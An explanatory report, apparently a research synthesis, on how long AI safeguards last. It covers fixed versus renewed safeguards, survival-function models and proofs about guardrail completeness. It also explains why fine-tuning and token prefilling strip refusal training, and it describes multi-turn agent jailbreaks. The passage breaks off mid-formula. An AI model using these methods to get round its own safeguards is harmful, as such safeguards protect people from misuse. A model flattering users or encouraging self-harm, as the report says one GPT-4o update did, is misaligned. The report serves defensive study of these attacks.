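# Fixed and continually renewed safeguards for AI systems, and how long they last

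## What makes a safeguard fixed or continually renewed?

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using an AI system for a specified harm, or stops the system from causing one. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and a service may close the accounts of people who keep asking. A *fixed* safeguard is one its maker does not or cannot change after release. A *renewed* safeguard is one its maker repeatedly updates, retrains or replaces as attacks and systems change. The same technique can be either, depending on who holds the model after release.

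### How developers build and release a language model

The text a language model produces depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and they fit on a single high-end graphics chip. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the model makes a mistake on an example.

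*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples and gains broad knowledge, but not any particular way of behaving. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may show it good answers to copy, or have people rate its answers and reward the ones they prefer. Refusal training, in which the model learns to decline prohibited requests, is part of this stage. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and put the whole system into use.

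Developers release AI models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and alter them.

Developers can add safeguards at each stage. Before pretraining, they can remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it. During fine-tuning, they can add refusal training and adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) and train the model to resist them. They can also use unlearning, which is meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. Once the model is finished, they can add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks the prohibited ones. They can also set account rules, check customers' identities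 and monitor for misuse.

### Who can change a safeguard after release

| Safeguard | In a hosted model | In an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The provider can redo it, at the price of another pretraining run | The maker can change only the next release; users can try to teach the missing material back |
| Refusal training | The provider can retrain and switch every user to the new version | The maker cannot reach existing copies; any user with the skill can remove it |
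| Guard classifier | The provider can update it at any time | Each user decides whether to run one |
| Account rules and monitoring | The provider can tighten them at any time | The maker has no accounts to watch |

The row on refusal training matters most because it shows that the same technique can be fixed or continually renewed, depending on whether the developer releases the model's weights. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its latest safety methods and filtered the pretraining data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, using the filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model. Neither step is specific to open-weight models. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the released model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI could then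 neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but nobody has to switch to it.

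So a safeguard in a released model is "fixed" only for the model's maker. OpenAI can't change the refusals in a model it has released, but everyone else can change them however they like, which is close to the worst arrangement for a defender. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards into limits on access, training that shapes the model's behaviour, and controls on inputs and outputs. It finds that access limits and input-output controls do not constrain someone who runs the weights directly. The only safeguards left are those the maker put into the weights before release.

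Many safeguards are partly fixed and partly renewed. A guard classifier on a hosted model is fixed between updates, so one that the provider updates once a year is fixed nearly all the time. A filter on training data can in principle be renewed by training the model again, but the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, and no provider will repeat that for each new attack. Companies that build products on open weights can add and renew their own classifiers, and according to the gpt-oss model card, some will need to. Those classifiers protect the company's product but don't change the downloadable weights.

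Hosting a model keeps users from seeing its weights but does not always keep them from changing those weights, because many providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning defeated the safety training of both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted one, and argues that restricting downloads therefore misses the real weakness. The paper is right that both kinds of model share this weakness, but a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, refuse the job or withdraw the service, though such checks are imperfect.

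### Three causes of decay

A safeguard stops working because of a change in the safeguard itself, the people attacking it or the system around it, not because of age alone. Each kind of change needs a different remedy.

**Someone alters the safeguard.** A model's refusals depend on its weights, so changing the weights can remove them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a few steps of fine-tuning, or pruning (deleting selected parts of the network), undid refusal training. Customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary work can also weaken its refusals by accident. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

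**Attackers learn.** People can find a way past a safeguard even when its maker has left it unchanged. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers, who need specific examples of a failure to train against it, patch the failures they have seen while attackers look for new ones. One crowdsourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that attackers publicly broke even one of the best defences of its day within hours of its release.

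**The system outgrows the safeguard.** Developers tested the refusals of early chatbots on single questions. Many models now work as agents, which use tools such as browsers, code and posting accounts to carry out tasks over many steps. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built an automated attacker that adopts an innocent persona, splits a harmful task into phases and pursues each phase through a conversation, adjusting after every refusal. In tests on 44 harmful scenarios, an agent built on Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 out of 100 for completing the harmful task when it received the request in one message, and 72.7 when the attacker could try up to ten plans. The agent scored 27.0 under an older multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, with the same tools. Attacks did not succeed more reliably in languages with little training data, although studies of chatbots had led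 people to expect this.

Talokar and colleagues' result is indirect evidence of decay, because they did not measure the same safeguard before and after the model acquired tools. They do show that good behaviour in chat is a poor guide to behaviour with tools, which is reason enough to doubt a test result from before the model had them.

Renewal addresses only some of these causes. A provider can patch against a new jailbreak and retest after adding a tool, but it can do nothing about changes made to a downloaded copy.

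### How to measure a lifetime

How long a safeguard lasts can reasonably be measured in at least three ways, by calendar time, attacker effort or the number of system updates. Regulators and customers want to know the calendar time. Attacker effort can be counted in hours of expert work, money or training steps (single adjustments of the weights during fine-tuning). The number of updates matters because each one may disturb protection that was working, and in the GPT-4o episode the update itself caused the failure. Retention means that an update keeps the protection earlier updates gave.

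The case for measuring security by an attacker's effort is older than language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply the mathematics of reliability to security breaches instead of machine failures, and found that time was the least suitable part. A system that nobody attacks may never be breached, so its long record is no evidence of strength. They proposed replacing time with effort, which includes money, skill, elapsed time and even practice on a different system. Qi and colleagues cite a similar measure for safes, the TL-15 rating, which means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it will stay secure for any number of years. One proposed method of tamper-resistant training was similarly claimed to resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, though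 Qi and colleagues dispute how far such claims hold when the attack varies slightly.

To convert the effort needed to break a safeguard into the time it will last, one must also know how much effort attackers spend per week. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats effort and calendar time separately in a simulation. Each would-be attacker progresses slowly against the safeguarded model until somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole range of prohibited requests. From then on, everyone progresses as fast as if the safeguard were absent, including those who did no work to find the jailbreak.

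The survival function puts all this in one expression. Let *T* be the amount of time or effort at which a safeguard first breaks. Then

S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the safeguard is still unbroken after an amount *t*. It starts at 1 and can only fall. Littlewood and colleagues write the same thing with effort in place of time. Talokar and colleagues use it with the number of attack plans tried, which lets them distinguish two models that both break in the end, one on the first plan and the other on the ninth. One must also state what counts as a break, since a single bad answer and a universal jailbreak are very different events.

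The hazard is the probability that the safeguard breaks in the next stretch of effort, given that it has held so far. Whether the hazard rises matters a great deal for renewal. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker guesses among *n* passwords and never repeats a guess. After *m* failures, the next guess succeeds with probability 1/(n − m), so each failure raises the hazard. If the owner changes the password, the attacker loses that progress.

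In a hypothetical example, a safeguard has a 5% chance of breaking in the first ten hours of expert attack, 10% in the next ten if it has held, then 15%, and so on as the attackers learn. S, the chance that it is still holding after 20 hours, is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A second provider starts with the same safeguard but renews it after every 20 hours of attack, and each renewal resets the hazard to 5%.

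| Hours of attack | S, never renewed | S, renewed every 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

If attackers put in 20 hours a week, they take four weeks to reach those 80 hours. If the product becomes famous and they put in a combined 80 hours a day, they reach the bottom row by the first evening, and a provider that renews the safeguard on a fixed schedule, rather than according to attackers' effort, will not yet have renewed it.

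The gain in the right-hand column comes entirely from the rising hazard. If the chance of a break had stayed at 10% in every ten hours, restoring the safeguard to its original state would have changed nothing, and only a better safeguard would have helped. Littlewood and colleagues leave open which pattern real attackers follow, because attackers learn and share, which raises the hazard, but also abandon lines of attack that haven't worked. The example also favors renewal by assuming that attackers carry nothing over from one version to the next and that no update opens a new hole.

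S(t) also covers only the time until the first break. That is enough for weights on a stranger's computer, because the developer cannot repair them. A hosted safeguard may break and be repaired many times, so it also matters how long each gap stayed open and what people did with it.

### Design it in, or keep it up

Researchers disagree about where protection should come from. Some want it built into the model so thoroughly that it needs no upkeep. Developers lose control of a model once it has been downloaded, so, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues, everything done before release matters more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accordingly calls on developers to embed safeguards in the model itself. Refusal training seems poorly suited to this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work which found that fine-tuning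 usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model and that a little more training can revive. A model that never learned the dangerous material has no such abilities to revive, and its protection does not depend on a company's continued attention, budget or existence.

This camp does not claim that its safeguards are permanent. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make undoing it onerous. They also ask what data filtering can do when harmful and useful abilities are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer networks. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, judges data filtering to be the more robust approach for open-weight models, but says the techniques as a whole are immature.

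The other camp favours continually renewed safeguards because attackers see a finished defence before choosing how to attack it. Peng and colleagues observe that no defence has yet proved invulnerable, and that a decade of work and thousands of papers on fooling image-recognition systems brought, in the phrase they quote, "limited progress". They therefore propose watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each family of them soon after it appears. This depends on the provider recognising a jailbroken answer after sending it, which Peng and colleagues assume is possible. They grant that the approach suits some kinds of misuse better than others. Blocking a jailbreak afterwards doesn't help if the attacker needed only one answer.

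Developers who release a model's weights have little choice between the two approaches, because they can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people run. Developers who host a model can use both, but the two compete for the same staff and money. Disagreement about which to favor for hosted models depends on two questions that researchers can investigate. One is how much dangerous ability a developer can leave out without damaging the model's usefulness, and the other is how much harm occurs between a new attack and its fix.

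## Can a fixed safeguard cover every possible attack?

The long record of broken defences, which supporters of continual renewal cite, doesn't prove that a lasting defence is impossible. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that nobody can build one. He offers a proof that every finite set of guardrails misses some harmful prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean nearly everything this report calls a safeguard, from cleaning training data to running filters alongside a model.

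### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, finite set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns how far a text can be compressed. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a million digits from rolls of a die almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits. Chaitin showed that no fixed set of rules can prove that any particular text needs a program longer than a certain limit, which depends on the rules, even though nearly all long texts do need one.

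Vassilev uses *policy* to mean the host organisation's division of prompts into those it accepts and those it blocks, and Γ to mean the set of prompts it blocks. A *checker* is a program that takes a claim and a proposed proof, and returns 1 when the claim is true and the proof establishes it. He treats guardrails as checkers, reasoning that an AI system decides everything by computation, including whether a prompt breaks the rules.

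1. Γ is infinite. Take any prompt in it and put a harmless remark about the weather in front, with an instruction to ignore the remark. The result is a longer prompt that also belongs in Γ, so Γ has no longest member.
2. Pick a number *n*, and consider the claim that every program which prints a certain prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the claim is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
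3. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts a proof of the claim for some *x*. The program then prints *x* and stops.
4. This program is short. The number *n* appears in it once and takes up about log₂ *n* bits (20 bits when *n* is a million), and the rest has a fixed length. For large *n*, the whole program is far shorter than *n* bits.
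5. If the program ever stopped, it would have printed *x* despite being shorter than *n* bits. The claim would then be false of *x*, although the checker had just accepted a proof of it. A sound checker never does that, so the search never ends, and the checker can't confirm the claim for any prompt at all.

So for every checker, there is a truth it can't verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. He adds a second version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once (the context window). This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still far too large to test them all.

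NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, a June 2026 news release that followed the paper's publication in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, concludes from it that developers should give up the "one and done" model of security. It recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against the prompts they find, and that operators be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. Vassilev doesn't promise that these measures will make a system secure, but aims to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend. He notes that finding and using unknown flaws in conventional software has often required a state's resources.

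### Gaps in the argument

This is reasonable advice, but the proof does little to support it. The unprovable claim in step 5 is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need that length to block the prompt. A spam filter can block a message without calculating how far it compresses. The prompt also comes from Γ, the set of prompts the policy already blocks. The search program in step 3 needs some way to tell which prompts belong to Γ, and step 4 assumes that a program of fixed length can do this. Such a program would be very close to the complete filter that the paper concludes cannot exist. Vassilev may well be right that every real policy misses something, but the paper asserts this without proving it.

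As it stands, the conclusion is also false. A guard that refuses every prompt is a finite policy, and no attack gets past it. Vassilev's definition of an aligned system would exclude such a guard, because it requires the system to process acceptable prompts as well as block undesirable ones, but his proof never uses the part about acceptable prompts. The finite version has a similar flaw. A complete list of the harmful prompts that fit in a context window exists mathematically, but it is too large to use. A defender also doesn't need one rule per prompt, since a single rule against a phrase covers every prompt that contains it.

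At least for computer programs, there is a sound proof that no fixed safeguard can block every attack and still let all legitimate requests through. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. The program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. A program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe if it succeeds is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe on finding one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can certify the program. A rulebook that approved every safe program and no unsafe one could be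 used to tell whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

A strict gatekeeper can still be safe. If it approves only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe, it will never approve a bad one, but it will also reject some useful ones. Pérez-Acle classified every possible toy system with three, four and five internal states, and found that this simple rule admitted 71.9% of the safe systems at three states but only 47.3% at five. The guard that refuses everything is the extreme case, because it rejects every useful program. A chat filter judges a request, not everything that a program might later do, so the theorem applies to chatbots only by analogy. It applies more directly to agents that write and run code.

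None of these results shows how often the misses occur. A prompt that evades a policy might be a book-length string of gibberish that no attacker will ever type, and Vassilev notes that his proof gives no method for finding one. His evidence that misses are common comes from experiments, including a public competition in which, by his account, prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Pérez-Acle measured how often misses occur for programs. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status was known. But Pérez-Acle also tested seven quick gatekeepers, each against a program designed to run that gatekeeper on the program's own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. All seven failed at every time limit, although random testing would have made them look very reliable.

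The theorem also gives no reason to prefer renewed safeguards to fixed ones, so any advantage of renewal has to come from what happens between versions. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so if Vassilev's conclusion holds for the version that a provider released in January, it holds for February's version too. In the NIST release he says much the same of mathematics, where adding statements to repair a gap leaves one back at the start. Checking each version as it comes out doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, for a class of checking schemes with bounded resources, a system can evolve so that it passes at every stage while persistently violating the property under test.

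### Majumdar and Chavan's reply

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, take that as their subject. They accept that a single set of guardrails misses something, and ask what a defender can achieve by changing it repeatedly. Their model proceeds in rounds. At round *t*, Xₜ is the attack surface, meaning all the attacks that the system currently admits. An attack may be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the tools the model can use. The covered set Dₜ contains the attacks against which the current defence works. The vulnerable set is whatever remains:

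Vₜ = Xₜ \ Dₜ,

that is, every attack in Xₜ that is not in Dₜ. The model makes three assumptions.

- Discovery: in every round, each attack still in Vₜ has a probability of at least ε of turning up, whatever has happened so far.
- Effective repair: the defender fixes every discovered attack before the next round.
- Retention: no update undoes earlier protection, so Dₜ never loses a member.

Suppose the attack surface is fixed and contains *N* attacks. Follow one of them. If it is still open, it turns up in this round with probability at least ε, the defender repairs it, and it never reopens. Its chance of surviving one round is therefore at most 1 − ε, and its chance of surviving *t* rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. Let *T* be the first round at which no attack remains open. The chance that at least one attack survives can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

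P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually finishes with probability 1. The rounds don't have to be independent, and testers may change their methods as long as no open attack's chance of discovery drops below ε.

Finding every attack can take a long time. Majumdar and Chavan simplify the bound on the number of rounds to t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε, where N is the number of attacks, ε is the chance of discovering each one per round, and δ is the tolerated chance that any remain. With 10,000 attacks, a 1% chance of discovery, and 95% confidence that none remain, this gives ln(200,000)/0.01, or 1,221 rounds (the original inequality gives 1,215). At one round a week, that is more than 23 years. Most of the benefit comes much earlier, because the average number of attacks still open is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which falls from 10,000 to about 66 by round 500. Doubling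 the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds to the total, whereas halving the chance of discovery doubles it, so a defender should worry more about how hard the hardest attacks are to find than about how many exist.

This is consistent with the claim that every policy misses some attack, because these *N* attacks are only a finite part of everything an attacker could try. If every available defence missed at least one of the *N*, repair and retention could not both hold.

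The bound depends mainly on the discovery assumption, which real testing could easily violate. If testers never try a certain language or tool, ε is zero for the attacks that depend on it, and the bound guarantees nothing. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of discovery may decline over time, provided that the chances from all the rounds add up to infinity. If the chance of finding an attack in round *t* is 1/t, starting from round 2, the attack has a 1/n chance of remaining undiscovered through round *n*, so the testers eventually find it. If the chance is 1/t², the attack has a 50% chance of never being found, even if testing continues for ever.

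A fixed attack surface is also unrealistic for a product that keeps gaining features. Longer context windows allow attacks that were previously too long to fit, and new tools allow attacks that previously had nothing to act on. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the attack surface Xₜ grow without end. If an attack *x* becomes possible at round a(x) and has at least an εₓ chance of being discovered in each round from then on, the probability that it is still open at round *t* is at most (1 − εₓ)^(t − a(x)). Every individual attack is eventually repaired. But if there are infinitely many attacks and each version of the defence covers only finitely many, then at every moment at least one attack is uncovered.

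This guarantee allows a system to become less safe over time, even though every attack is eventually blocked. In a hypothetical case, two new attacks become possible every day and the defender blocks one a day, in order of arrival. The defender blocks attack number 500 on day 500, and every other attack is also blocked eventually. But the number of unblocked attacks grows by one every day, reaching 365 after a year.

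### Repairing whole families at once

We have so far assumed that each repair stops only the attack that prompted it. This is too pessimistic, because many prompts exploit the same weakness, and fixing that weakness stops them all. Majumdar and Chavan call a group of attacks that one repair can stop a *patch region*. Suppose that, while any attack in region *i* is open, the chance of discovering the region in each round is at least ηᵢ. Then the earlier derivation works with regions in place of attacks, and P(T > t) is at most the sum of (1 − ηᵢ)ᵗ over the regions.

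To see how much this matters, suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers draw one at random in each round. When *k* attacks remain open, a draw hits one of them with probability k/1,000, so the next repair takes 1,000/k rounds on average. Adding up these waits from *k* = 1,000 down to *k* = 1 gives

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds.

The last ten attacks take an average of 2,929 rounds to find, because by then nearly every attack the testers draw no longer works. If the same 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each repair stops a whole family, the average total falls to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds. Renewal looks practical here because the repairs generalise, and Peng and colleagues' proposal to block each family of jailbreaks soon after it appears relies on the same effect.

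Repairs don't have to be perfect. If only a quarter of them cleared their family, and the failed ones didn't weaken earlier protection, the average would rise from 29 rounds to about 117, still far below 7,485. The average would rise more if testers found some families much less often than others. If they came across one of the ten only once in a thousand rounds, they would need a thousand rounds on average just to find that family.

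These theorems allow the defender to treat all prompts as one family and block every one, which would satisfy the assumptions after a single round. To prevent this, Majumdar and Chavan propose a test for every update. The defender keeps a growing collection of attacks it has already repaired and another of harmless prompts, and deploys a new filter only if it blocks everything in the first collection and nothing in the second. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, using attacks from an existing scanner called garak. The test also checks retention, but only for the prompts in the collections, so a paraphrase of a repaired attack may still work, and the filter may still block a harmless request that nobody included.

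The paper gives conditions for success but no evidence that any provider meets them. Its examples of how attacks are discovered include reports from real incidents, where the repair comes after the harm. The other half of the paper is a game-theoretic model, with illustrative numbers, of how much a defender should spend on finding attacks and on repairs.

### Guarantees against a limited set of attacks

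A defender can get a guarantee that lasts without renewal by limiting the attacks it covers. *Certified robustness* is a proof that a defence withstands every attack of a specified kind and size. One example is erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024. It covers attacks that disguise a harmful request by adding a limited number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads).

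Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence makes 21 versions of the prompt by removing between 0 and 20 tokens from the end, then runs a safety filter on each. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt. One version must be the original request, so if the filter flags that request, no addition of up to 20 tokens can get it past the defence. This holds however clever the attacker is, however long they try and whatever they learn from earlier failures. In terms of the survival function, the hazard from these attacks stays at zero as long as the filter stays the same.

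The computation required grows quickly as the permitted attacks become more general. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the defence has to check every possible combination of deletions. For a prompt of 100 tokens with at most three insertions, that means 166,751 versions. The defence also blocks a legitimate prompt whenever a shortened version of it looks harmful. It could block a question about building a bomb shelter, for example, because deleting "shelter" leaves a question about building a bomb.

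Majumdar and Chavan note that the guarantee is also only as good as the filter. If the filter recognises 90 out of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the certificate protects against disguised versions of those 90, and the other ten get through undisguised. Attackers can also go beyond the limit by rewording the request, putting it inside a story or spreading it over a long conversation, and the proof covers none of these. The guarantee also assumes that the filter is running, but users of a downloaded model can choose whether to run it.

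## Why does safety training weaken when a model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, even by accident, because nothing in the usual procedure protects them.

In ordinary fine-tuning, each example pairs a request *x* with a desired answer, which is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

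which falls as the model gives each token of the desired answer a higher probability. L has no term for requests outside the data. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on nothing but database queries, a change that improves the queries and wrecks the refusals lowers the loss just as much as one that improves the queries and leaves the refusals alone. This would matter less if safety training had removed the model's harmful abilities, but it mostly changes whether the model uses them.

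### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested both with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

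| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no toxic content, written to encourage obedience (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
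| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Ten examples are too few to teach a model 11 kinds of misconduct, so the fine-tuning must have exposed abilities the model already had. The rate measures how readily the model complied more than how dangerous its answers were, since the scoring ignored how much harm an answer could do in practice.

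The last two rows are more surprising, because Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary datasets that a well-meaning customer might use. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Refusals also weakened more when the researchers used a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger.

### Newer models

Later studies found the same weakness in newer open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), five models answered many harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca data in which as little as 1% of the examples were harmful.

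*DataRx* (2026) found that a higher learning rate generally made models more accurate at the customer's task. Together with the 2023 result on learning rates, this suggests that a customer who looks only at accuracy may choose a rate that weakens the model's refusals. *DataRx* also disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning customers who train a model for one task are unlikely to make it harmful.

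The evidence on hosted models is more encouraging. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the test by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned models were safer on average than the original, although the results varied widely between runs. The job log recorded a safety evaluation. OpenAI had evidently added protections since 2023, but an outsider can't tell which ones made the difference.

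It is hard to say how often fine-tuning accidentally weakens safety training outside the laboratory. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined publicly posted derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, but its sample is hand-picked and includes versions that people had made unsafe on purpose, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

### Safety a few tokens deep

The best-known explanation of why a little fine-tuning can undo safety training comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer has begun that way, even a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful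 answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

To locate the effect of safety training, they took a harmful answer to each request and showed its first *k* − 1 tokens to both the base model and the safety-trained one. Each model then gave a probability for every possible next token. The researchers compared the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

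D = Σᵥ P_safe(v) log [P_safe(v) / P_base(v)],

where *v* runs over the possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose that at the first position the safety-trained model gives a 95% chance to a refusal word and the base model gives 10%. Counting everything else as a single alternative, D is about 2.0. If, twenty tokens later, the models give the next word of the harmful answer 60% and 55%, D is only about 0.005. The actual measurements on Llama and Gemma models had this general shape, with a large divergence over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

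The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* shows why this is fragile:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(the rest of h | x, h₁).

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest, given that token, may stay close to 1. In that case, a model that gets past the first token will almost certainly complete the harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

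Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers for training don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Training that rewards a model for its own good answers has the same gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples has its largest effect on those opening tokens. The safety-trained model gives them a very low probability, so they produce the largest losses and adjustments to the model. In a run with 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

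Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Safety-trained chat models often open helpful answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a dataset of database queries start with the query itself. This mismatch again causes large adjustments at the first tokens, which the researchers suspect spill over into refusals. That explanation fits the timing on Samsum, a dataset for summarising conversations, where the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

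Other researchers explain the weakness differently. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several rival accounts, including that refusals depend on a small part of the weights and that the much larger volume of pretraining data pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side that steers harmful requests towards refusal, and that this also explains why the refusals can be recovered. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's internal activity as the answer gets longer, provided that the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The internal activity may therefore still reflect the harm deep into an answer, even though this has little effect on what the model writes. These accounts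 can't all be complete, but they are compatible with the main point that the model had the harmful ability all along.

### Accidents and attacks need different remedies

In their work on durability, Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety (whether a typical user will remove a safeguard by accident) from worst-case security (whether any attacker can remove it on purpose). The remedies tried in the 2024 paper show how much the two differ.

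One remedy was to train the model to switch to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, often followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Attacks that added computer-optimised suffixes to defeat refusals still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

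The other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Let Δₜ be the log-probability that the original model gives to token *t* of the desired answer, minus the log-probability that the model being trained gives to it. The new method multiplies the ordinary adjustment for that token by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + e^(−βₜΔₜ)).

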